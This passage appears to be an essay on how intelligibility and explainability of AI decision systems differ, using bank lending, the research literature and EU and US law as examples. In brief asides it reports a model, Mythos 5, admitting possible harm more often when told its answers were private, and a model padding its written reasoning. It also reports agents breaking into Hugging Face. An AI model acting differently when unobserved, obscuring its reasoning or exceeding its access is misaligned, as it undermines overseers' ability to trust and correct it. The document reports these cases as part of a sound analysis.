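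Zerilli thinks an explanation is often good enough if it describes the decision in terms of something like beliefs and goals, which makes it short enough to understand, and predicts what the system will do with other inputs. Its predictions should be much better than chance and at least as accurate as those that officials' explanations give of their own decisions. The explanation doesn't have to match the internal process. For instance, if a parole system's behaviour fits the rule that young people with no previous offences are low-risk, a prisoner can use the rule to challenge a score. Zerilli accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation.

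His argument concerns systems that learn from labelled examples to make one kind of prediction, such as a risk score. The explanations he defends usually come from people studying such a system, not from the system itself. He sees no reason to think these explanations would be less accurate than human reasons, partly because the systems are too simple to have deceptive motives.

That assumption does not carry over to large language models. Mythos 5's answers included admissions of possible harm more often when researchers described the answers as private. Astra can fill its written reasoning with irrelevant text on request. There is also reason to expect errors even from a model with no motive to deceive, because it learned its explanations from people, whose minds may work quite differently. People have had a long time to correct their theory of human behaviour through experience of one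 another, but that theory was wrong when applied to a network's arithmetic.

The theory fails for people too, as the shoppers showed, and defenders of equal treatment could point this out. But institutions do not rely on people's own accounts of their reasons when a lot depends on those accounts. If a rejected job applicant alleges discrimination, a court can compare how the employer treated similar candidates, read the emails and question the manager under oath. A bank that accepted its model's explanation without any such checks would be holding the model to a lower standard than a court would apply to the manager.

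Some checks are also much easier to do on a model than on a person. A bank can rerun a model thousands of times on the same loan application with one fewer missed payment, but it can't return a loan officer to the moment before a decision to run the same test. Requiring banks to do this with models helps applicants, and it isn't unfair to the model, which has no claim to equal treatment here.

A refused applicant needs the same kind of short, predictive reason whether a person or a model made the decision. Zerilli's comparison therefore holds for what an explanation should contain, but not for how far to trust one that nobody has checked.

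## How intelligibility and explainability differ

People who argue about machine explanations often use the same words for different things. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), researchers interviewed 15 people from industry and academia about explaining software that processes language. Seven thought "explainability" and "interpretability" were interchangeable, and the rest disagreed. Ten took "interpretability" to mean understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of its output. Zhong (2026) describes the same division in published research in *GFGE*. In *Explainability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Sokol and Flach (2021) list 17 such terms, from "transparency" to "sensemaking", and give examples of circular definitions, such as "something is explainable when we can interpret it".

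Many researchers offer no definition. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine-learning conferences. The model classified 77% as proposing a new method but only 11% as formally defining what an explanation was supposed to achieve. These figures are approximate, because the researchers agreed with 88% of the model's answers that they checked by hand.

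The confusion matters outside research too. A bank that advertises "explainable" lending could mean that its engineers can follow the model or that its customers get reasons, and it could provide either without the other. Two definitions keep these promises apart:

- Intelligibility is whether suitably placed people, above all the builders, can understand how a system gets from inputs to outputs well enough to predict and correct it.
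- Explainability is whether a particular audience can get an accurate and usable account of why an output occurred.

Intelligibility concerns a whole system and the people who can change it, while explainability concerns an output and depends on who is asking. The refusal of an application may be explainable to a regulator who employs statisticians but not to the applicant.

### The same words with other meanings

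NIST, the US government's standards institute, makes a similar distinction but uses the words differently. Its *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines explainability as "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation", which covers how a system made a decision. That is close to intelligibility. It defines interpretability as "the meaning of AI systems' output" in the context of what its designers built the system to do. This covers why the system made the decision and what the decision means to the user, so it is closer to explainability.

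The match is not exact. NIST's interpretability includes knowing what an output means, and an applicant may know that a score of 2 means a refusal without knowing what produced the score. NIST also recommends adapting descriptions of how a system works to each user's role and skill, but a system can be intelligible to its builders even if no one describes it to outsiders.

Writers on the ethics of AI often use a broader word, explicability. In its best-known form, this principle combines intelligibility (how a system works) with accountability (who is responsible for the way it works). Its supporters add it to the four traditional principles of medical ethics, which are doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and acting justly. They argue that people cannot judge whether a system does good or harm unless they understand what it is doing. Intelligibility in this sense is close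 to the definition above, except that it extends to the general public. Accountability is different from both intelligibility and explainability. A bank can name the director responsible for its lending model even if nobody there knows how the model works or can give an applicant a reason.

In *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2019) says he thinks some decisions of advanced AI will be unexplainable and incomprehensible. A decision is unexplainable if no explanation of it can be "both 100% accurate and comprehensible". It is incomprehensible if no human can completely understand any 100% accurate explanation of it.

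Read literally, unexplainability and incomprehensibility are almost the same claim. If no human can completely understand any accurate explanation of a decision, then no explanation of it is both accurate and comprehensible to humans, and the reverse is also true. But Yampolskiy supports them with different arguments. He argues for unexplainability on the grounds that a useful explanation has to be shorter than the model, and that some information cannot be shortened without loss. For incomprehensibility, he argues that people may lack the intelligence, memory or attention to follow an explanation even when they have it.

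Unexplainability is therefore closer to a lack of explainability, and incomprehensibility to a lack of intelligibility, but both set a much higher standard. Engineers can often predict and correct a system without understanding it completely. Yampolskiy gives the example of a loan model that uses a hundred facts about each applicant. He says an explanation that cites only the top two would be inaccurate because the other 98 contributed. But a counterfactual explanation can leave out most of the facts without being false, which is also a problem for Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong.

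### Explainable in the way that salt and magnets are

The philosophers of science Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, deny that complex networks are hard to explain. They take a network with 18 layers that sorts mammograms by the density of the breast tissue, and apply four established theories of scientific explanation to it:

- In a deductive-nomological explanation, laws and particular facts logically entail what happened. The network's weights, the values of the pixels and the rule that the most probable category wins together entail the classification.
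- In an inductive-statistical explanation, a statistical law makes an event probable. Facts about the training make it probable that the network's classifications are accurate.
- A causal-mechanical explanation cites the processes and interactions that led to an event, such as the signals passing from layer to layer.
- A new mechanist explanation identifies the parts and activities that regularly produce the result. Here the parts are the network's nodes and layers.

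None of these theories limits how complicated an explanation may be. A deduction with ten million premises can be as valid as one with ten. Erasmus and colleagues conclude that adding complexity to an explanation never makes the thing it explains less explainable. Complexity can, however, prevent understanding, which also depends on the person. On their view, understanding something requires being able to explain it, but people can explain things they do not understand.

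Erasmus and colleagues define interpretation as "something that one does to an explanation to make it more understandable", and interpretability as the ability to provide an interpretation. Suppose a network returns the size of a number without its sign, so that both 3 and −3 give 3. Someone who cares only about positive numbers can replace this explanation with a simpler one, that the network returns whatever it receives. Erasmus and colleagues call this a local interpretation, and it is exactly true for positive numbers. Another method is to train a decision tree, which reaches its answer through a series of questions, to imitate the network. But a tree that accurately imitates a useful network tends to be very large, so the gain in understanding can disappear as accuracy improves.

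Their "explainability" is closer to having a complete record of the calculation, so it matches neither of the definitions above. Builders with full access can usually get such a record. An applicant who received it would have an accurate explanation but could not use it. Their "understanding" matches intelligibility when the person doing the understanding is a builder. Interpretation can serve either purpose, since one version of an explanation may help an engineer and another an applicant.

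Prasetya, in *ANNs and Unifying Explanations*, objects that they left out a fifth theory, the unificationist theory, on which complexity does matter. It holds that the best explanations derive many kinds of facts from a few patterns of argument. Newton's laws, for example, cover planets, tides and cannonballs. The mammogram network needs an enormous number of weights to derive conclusions about breast tissue alone, so Prasetya concludes that it is not explainable in this sense. Erasmus and Brunet (2022) reply in *Interpretability and Unification* that "unimpressive explanations are still explanations". They add that researchers apply the same methods to many different networks, which provides some unification.

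Both sides accept that asking in what sense a network is explainable is better than asking whether it is, and neither thinks a list of weights gives anyone much understanding. Prasetya's standard is more useful for builders because a few principles that cover many outputs would let engineers predict what a network will do with inputs they have not tried, whereas a separate deduction for each mammogram would not.

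### What different people need to know

Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, use "intelligible" for the whole family of words, covering anything people can know or infer about a system. They then divide intelligibility into three types according to what a person is trying to do:

- Affectees, such as loan applicants, need difference-making intelligibility. They need to know how the output would have changed if the inputs had been different.
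- Users, such as loan officers, need function-based intelligibility. They need to know what the system is trying to do and in which conditions it works.
- Engineers need causal-process intelligibility. They need to know enough about the internal steps to change them.

A person's goal, not their job title, determines which group they belong to. A regulator who wants to find the internal source of a bias counts as an engineer here.

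Causal-process intelligibility matches intelligibility as defined above, and difference-making intelligibility is close to explainability. Function-based intelligibility falls between them, because it concerns the whole system but not its inner workings. Zhou and Danks think developers can usually supply it from their design documents if they have tested the system properly. That condition matters for a trained model, because the documents record what the developers wanted and training may have produced something else.

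Their example of the difference-making type is a system whose output is x² − y². Someone can know this formula without knowing how the system calculates it, as was also true of the two small networks that both gave the gap between two numbers.

The typology is a good guide to who should receive which type of intelligibility, but it uses that one word for all three types. A company could therefore truthfully call its model intelligible because customers know which inputs matter, even if its own engineers could not repair it.

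### Four lending systems

Suppose a bank has four ways of deciding on loans. The two definitions give these results:

| System | Do its builders understand it? | Can the applicant get an accurate, usable account? |
|---|---|---|
| A short credit rule that the bank keeps secret | Yes | Yes, but the bank withholds it |
| A deep network with a chart of how much each input mattered | No | Not from the chart alone |
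| A decision tree with 10,000 branches | Each decision, but not the whole | Usually |
| A network whose mechanism only specialists can follow | The specialists do | Not in the specialists' terms |

The secret rule is both intelligible and explainable, since an employee could explain a refusal in a sentence. The bank has not done so, and may reply that it cannot because a contract with its supplier forbids disclosure. The rule is still worth calling explainable, because a new contract or law would fix the problem without any research.

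Zhou and Danks point out that companies can tell people which inputs made a difference without revealing how a system works. That is true of a large network but not of a very short rule. The bank's original hand-written rule gave 2 points per £10,000 of income and subtracted 3 per missed payment, with a pass mark of 3. The bank could not keep this rule secret if it explained many refusals, even if it told applicants only what income would have been enough. An applicant with two missed payments would be told £45,000, and one with a single missed payment £30,000. If they compared letters and guessed that the rule was a simple sum, they could work out that each missed payment raises the required income by £15,000 and that someone with none needs to earn £15,000.

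The chart has the form of an explanation, but the definitions also require an explanation to be accurate and usable. An applicant may be unable to tell from the chart whether fixing one problem would be enough, as the two lending rules with identical scores showed. Even a correct chart may leave out what the reader needs. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe an image that correctly highlights a lesion in a mammogram, but the radiologist had already found the lesion, and the image does not help with the diagnosis or the next step. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed about a recent project, 23.5% had either not checked whether the explanations were faithful or had assumed that they were.

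The decision tree is a harder case. If its branches are about equally long, it needs at most 14 yes-or-no questions to reach any of its 10,000 endings, because 2^14 is 16,384. A person can therefore follow one applicant's path, even though the whole tree is too large to keep in mind. Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes the size of a model from the work needed to produce one answer, and concludes that a deep decision tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. Yampolskiy similarly says that if a network were converted into a vast series of "if" statements, people could read them but not understand them.

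The tree is intelligible for some purposes and not for others, depending on what the builders need to predict and correct. They can predict one decision by following its path, and correct it by changing the ending. They may be unable to predict what will happen if they change the first question, which affects every applicant. However, they can write a program that checks all 10,000 endings and reports, for example, whether any applicant's approval ever depends on a postcode. Builders can rarely check a deep network this completely.

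The path is not always a good reason for a refusal either. It might include the answer "income below £30,000" even though applicants above £30,000 would also have been refused by another route. Sokol and Flach suggest having software search a large tree for a similar case with a different outcome, which would be more useful to the applicant than 14 answers. They also cite research in which people without technical training looked at a drawing of a tree and wrongly assumed that the first question was the most important.

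The last system is a hypothetical network that reads two years of daily bank balances and breaks them into overlapping waves, some a week long and some a month or a year. Specialists have worked out how it combines the waves. They can predict its decisions and have corrected a fault in it, so it is intelligible. They tell a refused applicant that her 28-day wave is weak compared with her 7-day wave, which is true but gives her nothing to act on.

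Under these definitions, the system is intelligible but not explainable to her. It is less clear whether this is due to the system itself or to the specialists' efforts to explain it. Somebody might translate the finding as "your balance does not follow a monthly pay cycle", or an accountant might be able to use the original version on her behalf. A system should count as unexplainable to an audience only after people have seriously tried to find a translation.

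Whether an explanation is usable also depends on what the person wants to do with it. Moshkovitz and colleagues say that an accurate explanation can be useless in practice if acting on it would require people to change something they cannot, such as their age or race. That is true for a loan applicant who wants to qualify next year. But an applicant who learns that the bank would have approved the same application from someone of another race has very useful evidence for a discrimination claim.

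### Accuracy without understanding

An account of one decision can be accurate even if nobody understands the system that made the decision. For example, a bank can check a counterfactual explanation by running the changed application through the system, without knowing how the system gets from an application to a decision.

The applicant needs to understand the refusal rather than the network, so this seems compatible with Sokol and Flach's definition of explainability. They define it as a process in which a person reasons about information from a system, using what they already know, and comes to understand. They also describe two ways of understanding an electric light. One person may know only that flipping the switch turns on the bulb, while another knows how the circuit works. The first person's knowledge is accurate and enough for everyday use, but of little help in repairing a broken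 circuit.

General claims about a system are harder to establish without understanding how it works. Suppose the bank wants to tell customers that an extra missed payment never helps an application. If it records 50 yes-or-no facts about each person, there are more than a million billion possible applicants, too many to test. It could add a missed payment to 3,000 randomly chosen refused applications and find that none becomes an approval. If one in every 1,000 such cases were an exception, a sample of this size would contain none only about 5% of the time. The bank could be fairly confident that exceptions are rare among people like its past applicants, but not that there are none, or that the claim will hold for a new kind of customer. With the hand-written rule, anyone can see from reading it that there are no exceptions.

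Tests of this kind are not enough to establish what happened inside the system. To confirm that the model refused an applicant because it represented her as self-employed, engineers would have to find where the network represents self-employment and change that representation. They would need to understand that part of the network, though not all of it.

A claim can be true of a system but false of the world. In Zhou and Danks's example, removing a symptom from a patient's record would change a computer's diagnosis, but treating the symptom would not cure the disease. Similarly, closing an unused credit card might raise an applicant's score without making her any more likely to repay.

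Zhou and Danks also argue that a false statement can make a system more intelligible, because they measure intelligibility by whether it helps people reach their goals. A slightly wrong description of a face recognition system does no harm if it is wrong only in conditions the user never meets. This is reasonable when the developers know the user's conditions, but a bank knows much less about what will happen to its applicants. If it tells a high earner that missed payments do not matter, and this is true only of high earners, she may still rely on it after losing her job. The bank could give her an equally simple but true statement by saying that missed payments do not matter at her present income.

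An explanation can also be accurate by luck. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 44.1% of respondents said that not knowing how to check the quality of explanations was a problem in their work. Builders who understand a system can check an explanation against what they know about how it works, while those who don't have to rely on tests and can vouch for the explanation only to the extent that they have tested it.

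## Whether the two should count as separate failures

A single failure can fit two definitions. Worn brakes make a car slow to stop and also make it fail its inspection, but a mechanic would record one fault. A bank's lending system could be similar. Its builders do not understand it, so nobody can tell applicants why it refuses them, and both are the same problem.

The case for counting two failures rests on four claims:

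- Each failure can occur without the other.
- They have different remedies. Builders who do not understand a system need research or a redesign, while an applicant without a reason needs disclosure or a better letter.
- They harm different people.
- Anyone who keeps a record of failures should separate those that differ in these ways.

A failure here means falling short of something that somebody needs or has a right to. The opacity of a system that recommends films, for example, is not a failure if nobody needs or has a right to an explanation of its recommendations.

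### Each failure without the other

A bank can understand its credit rule perfectly and still send a letter that gives no reason. If the bank uses a network that nobody understands, it can still give an applicant a true and useful account by rerunning the application with one fewer missed payment.

Explaining what happened inside a network requires understanding the network, but a bank can rerun an application without that understanding. Understanding a network does not always produce a usable explanation either. The specialists who worked out how a network represents bank balances as waves understood it well, but still had nothing usable to tell the applicant.

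Even when one failure causes the other, both need attention, because fixing the first does not repair the second.

### Remedies and the people affected

Hatherley and colleagues argue that people can address the ethical problems of using a black box without solving the technical problem of opening it. For example, a doctor who knows how reliable a system is may be justified in accepting or overriding its output without knowing how it works. They also recommend what other writers call institutional explanations, which cover such things as how the designers tried to avoid bias and whether they worked with the system's users. A company could publish such an account now, but that would not help the builders understand their network.

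Some remedies help with both failures. If a bank replaces its network with a readable rule, as Rudin recommends, its engineers can understand the system and honest letters become easier to write. But the bank could still go on sending letters without reasons.

The two failures also harm different people. A system that its builders cannot predict endangers anyone it might affect next, including people who will never ask for an explanation. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face, which had not asked them for anything. Failing to explain a refusal wrongs the person refused, even if the refusal was correct, because she cannot check or contest it.

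But two may seem an arbitrary number if different people suffer different failures. Zhou and Danks described three types of intelligibility for three groups of people. Hatherley and colleagues cite a scheme that lists four technical problems alone: explaining a whole model, explaining one output, inspecting a particular property of a model, and building a transparent model that performs as well as an opaque one.

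Whether to count one failure or two depends on what the record is for. If it is meant to decide who should act, the most useful question is whether anybody knows what the affected person needs to know, or could find out by running the system. Suppose a loan officer relies on a system that makes many mistakes about self-employed people. If the builders knew this and did not tell the officer, an email to the officer would have been enough. If they did not know, they have a problem with the system itself. This example fits the definition of explainability only loosely, because it concerns the whole system and not one refusal, but the answer still shows who has work to do. The record can note the audience as a further detail.

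A register with one heading would hide how much each remedy could achieve. Suppose a regulator investigates 100 complaints and finds the following:

- In 50, the builders did not understand the system and the applicant had no accurate, usable account.
- In 20, the builders did not understand the system but the applicant had a good account.
- In 30, the builders understood the system but the applicant had no good account.

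If the regulator counted the 100 complaints under a single heading, it would see only the total and not the two problems behind it. Improving the letters to applicants would still leave 70 complaints about systems that the builders could not reliably predict or correct, and at least 30 applicants would still lack a proper reason even if the builders understood their systems better.

### Whether a reliable system needs either

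Some philosophers of medicine think neither failure matters. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors have often relied on treatments without knowing how they work, and that they prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone discovered its mechanism. In his view, a treatment or a system should be judged by careful testing of whether it is accurate and does more good than harm. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma argued in 2021 that people can be justified in trusting an opaque algorithm if there is good evidence that it is reliable, such as a record of success and tests under varied conditions. On this view, the only failure to record is that a system is unreliable, because nobody needs to see inside a reliable one.

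This is a good reason not to call every opaque system a failure. A hospital that has tested a system on patients like its own, and keeps checking the results, may have all the control it needs. But tests cover only the conditions under which they were run. A wolf detector that relies on snow in the background can look reliable on winter photos and then miss a wolf photographed in summer. Engineers who know that it relies on snow can predict this mistake.

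Lending is also harder to test than medicine. Suppose a bank approves 6,000 of 10,000 applicants and 5,700 of them repay. It knows 95% of its approvals turned out well, but it never learns whether the 4,000 people it refused would have repaid. It could lend to a random sample of them to find out, which would cost money. Without such a test, it can't directly measure the reliability of its refusals, which are the decisions people complain about.

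A system that is right 99% of the time makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions, and an applicant who is turned down cannot tell from the accuracy rate whether their case is one of them. To contest the decision, the applicant needs to know what it depended on.

The reliability view is right that a record should include whether the decision was wrong. This can't be determined from whether either of the other failures occurred. A bank may understand its rule and truthfully tell an applicant that three missed payments led to the refusal, even though somebody else with the same name missed those payments.

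### Explanations without a mechanism

In *Does Explainability Require Transparency?*, Esposito (2023) argues that institutions can get the explanations they need without learning how a machine works. She draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who held that people communicate without access to one another's thoughts. A colleague asked to explain a decision restates it in a way that answers the question, rather than describing the activity of neurons. The explanation succeeds if the listener understands enough to respond, object or take the discussion further. Esposito thinks machines can do the same by producing accounts tailored to each user, which may differ from the process behind the output.

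This supports the claim that explainability does not require intelligibility, but it does not show that explanations are enough for everyone. Esposito mainly considers the people who receive explanations, while an engineer repairing a system needs to know what to change. She accepts in a footnote that if no one understands a machine, ignoring how it works could mean giving up control, which she calls "obviously risky".

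Her test is also too easy to pass. An applicant can understand and object to a false account as readily as a true one, but the objection will be to something that did not happen. The explanation must at least be true of how the system makes its decisions, even if it does not reveal the mechanism. Esposito wants explanations to give people some control over the machine's results, and a false one cannot do that. She adds that even a successful explanation does not guarantee people will use the results well.

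*A Plea for Inexplicability* (Weinberger, 2023) questions whether there is a failure at all. Weinberger thinks people treat inexplicability as a failure because Western culture assumes that humans can and should master the world. Many everyday events, such as a restaurant running out of one dish, have definite causes that are too tangled to trace. Machine learning can find useful patterns in such events. If nobody can explain a model that works, the reason may be that the world it learned from is complicated. Weinberger still supports efforts to make models interpretable, but objects to the idea that enough effort will always succeed.

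Weinberger is right that complexity is nobody's fault, but a bank is responsible for its decision to use a complex system. He himself says that people should ask for explanations where they are possible, as when a toilet won't flush, but not for every sparrow that falls. A loan refusal is more like the toilet, because the applicant is asking about one output of a system that the bank chose and can run again, not about why people in general fail to repay their debts. Similarly, builders fail when they deploy a system for a use in which people need them to correct it and they can't, not simply because its mechanism is complicated.

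### What European law requires

Courts and legislators have had to decide what firms owe people who are subject to automated decisions. The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, the score and other information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month.

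The Court of Justice ruled that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people in CK's position to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a firm cannot satisfy the law by sending a complex formula or a description of every step. The firm must provide an explanation even if its system is complex. The Court suggested that a counterfactual explanation, which would tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result, might be enough.

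Dun & Bradstreet had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, a firm that argues this must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret.

A complete record of a system's calculation does not count as an explanation, and a firm can break the law by failing to explain the system whether or not its engineers understand it. A court can therefore assess explanations separately from understanding. This does not prove that the philosophical distinction is right, because lawmakers also have to consider what they can enforce.

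The EU AI Act also gives people the right to ask a firm for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86, which RGPD's *Article 86* reproduces, covers decisions that a firm makes using the output of most of the high-risk systems listed in the Act's third annex. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that systems for assessing people's creditworthiness are high-risk.

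The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 also covers decisions that a bank employee makes after reading a score, though it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The two rights can overlap in such cases, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender gives it a determining role.

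It is unclear when Article 86 applies. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed most of its rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For lending systems, the new date is 2 December 2027. But the amended timetable, as reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, moves only three sections of Chapter III to that date. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on paper it has applied since 2 August 2026.

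It may have little effect yet. The amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that firms put on the market before the postponed rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly after that. Taken literally, this exempts every lending system now in use, although a court might read it more narrowly.

The EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a more immediate right. When a credit check involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation and for a person to review the decision. The directive's provisions apply from 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026).

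### What US lenders must say

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. Regulation B, which implements the Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of its decision. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them. It cannot just say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

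The official commentary on the regulation requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender considered. But the lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can cite low income and missed payments without stating whether fixing one of them would be enough for approval, which a counterfactual explanation would include.

The commentary also allows more than one way of choosing the principal reasons when a lender uses a scoring system. The lender can look for the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the people who only just passed, or furthest below all applicants. Suppose the scores are as follows:

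| Factor | Refused applicant | Average of those who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 10 | 14 | 20 |
| Payment history | 4 | 12 | 10 |

Compared with people who just passed, the applicant is 4 points short on income and 8 on payment history, so payment history is the main reason. Compared with all applicants, she is 10 points short on income and 6 on payment history, so income is the main reason. With only two factors, the lender would probably list both. With 50 factors and room for about four reasons, the two methods could produce different letters, and both letters would be acceptable.

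This procedure assumes that each factor has its own score, as in a hand-written rule. Deep networks have no such scores, so lenders that use them turn to methods such as SHAP, which can mislead.

In 2022, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if this prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for an adverse credit decision. On that reading, a lack of understanding can make a system unlawful to use, but only if it keeps the lender from giving those reasons. The Bureau can withdraw its guidance, but the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B.

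### Whether an unfaithful account is enough

On paper, a firm cannot meet these duties with a false account. European law requires it to disclose the principles "actually applied", and American law the factors actually considered. But the Court of Justice accepts that a counterfactual explanation may be enough, so a firm can comply by truthfully describing how the output depends on the input, without tracing what happened inside the network.

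In practice, a false account may go unnoticed. CK had an unusual advantage because the information she received contradicted the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had sent her a low score and a plausible story about her address, she would have had no reason to doubt it. The Austrian court's expert wanted the firm to disclose its formula, the value it gave each factor, and a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after CK's. With the list, CK could have checked whether the firm had used the rule it described. The Court of Justice did not require these disclosures in every case. It left regulators and courts to decide how much protected information an applicant can see.

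The reader's satisfaction can't replace such a check. Hatherley and colleagues cite one study in which explanations with no real content produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones, and another in which explanation methods produced reassuring accounts of untrained models. A regulator checking whether a bank's letters are true should therefore rerun a sample of the applications with the stated reasons changed.

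### When the user and the developer are different firms

Rerunning an application requires the right version of the system. In *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026), Piernot and Ana Jankov warn that the firm with the legal duty to explain often lacks the evidence. A decision may involve a model from one company, software from another and rules the user added. Business systems often record an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, the full prompt, the documents retrieved or the approval threshold. If the developer has since replaced the model, the bank may be unable to find out which version produced the refusal.

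Article 86 puts the duty to explain on the firm that uses the system. In CK's case, the duty fell on the firm that calculated the score, not the phone company that turned her away. An applicant may therefore have to ask two firms, neither of which has all the evidence.

The amended AI Act will require firms to share more with each other. A firm that adapts an existing product into a high-risk system, for example by making a general-purpose chatbot assess loans, generally takes on the legal duties of a provider. The original provider must then give it technical documents, access for testing, and information about "known limitations and failure modes", unless it clearly specified that its product should not be turned into a high-risk system. These rules have been postponed until December 2027, so a bank can be required to explain its loan decisions before its supplier is required to help.

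Even a fully cooperative supplier can disclose only what it knows. A government can set a deadline for a company to disclose its test results, but it cannot make researchers understand a network on schedule. Until they do, it can only fund the research or forbid the network's use.

### One refusal in two kinds of record

The AI Act also requires providers to report serious incidents. *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2026) stated in summer 2026 that the European Commission had not yet published its final guidance on how to report them. How failures are categorized affects what people would fix after such a report, as a hypothetical case shows.

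A nurse applies to a bank for a loan of £8,000. The bank uses an outside developer's network to assess applications, and the network refuses hers. Separate software writes the refusal letter and gives her income as the reason, because income has the highest attribution score. She gets a pay rise and applies again, but is refused. After she complains, the bank reruns her first application with incomes of up to £200,000, and the network refuses every one. It approves the original application once the bank fills in a three-month gap in her address history. The developer did not know that the network treated gaps this way and cannot say why it does.

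The record could look like this:

| | Single category | Intelligibility entry | Explainability entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The bank gave a wrong reason for a refusal by an opaque system | An address gap can cause a refusal, and the developer does not know why or for whom | The letter blamed income, but a higher income would not have changed the decision |
| People affected | The nurse | Future applicants with address gaps, and perhaps others | The nurse, and perhaps others who received letters from the same software |
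| Evidence | The complaint and the letter | The weights, training data and version history, which the developer holds | The application, the letter and the reruns, which the bank holds |
| Who must act | The bank | The developer, and the bank while it keeps using the network | The bank |
| When to close it | The nurse has a corrected letter | The developer can predict which gaps cause refusals and has corrected any fault | The nurse has a reason that the bank has checked, and a chance to contest the decision |

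The two entries should refer to each other, since a developer who had known about the address gaps could have warned the bank. But even without a warning, the bank could have discovered the error by rerunning the application with a higher income before sending the letter.

If the two were recorded as a single entry, the bank could correct the letter and close the case. The network would still be in use, and the next applicant who had spent three months abroad could get the same refusal, this time with an accurate letter.
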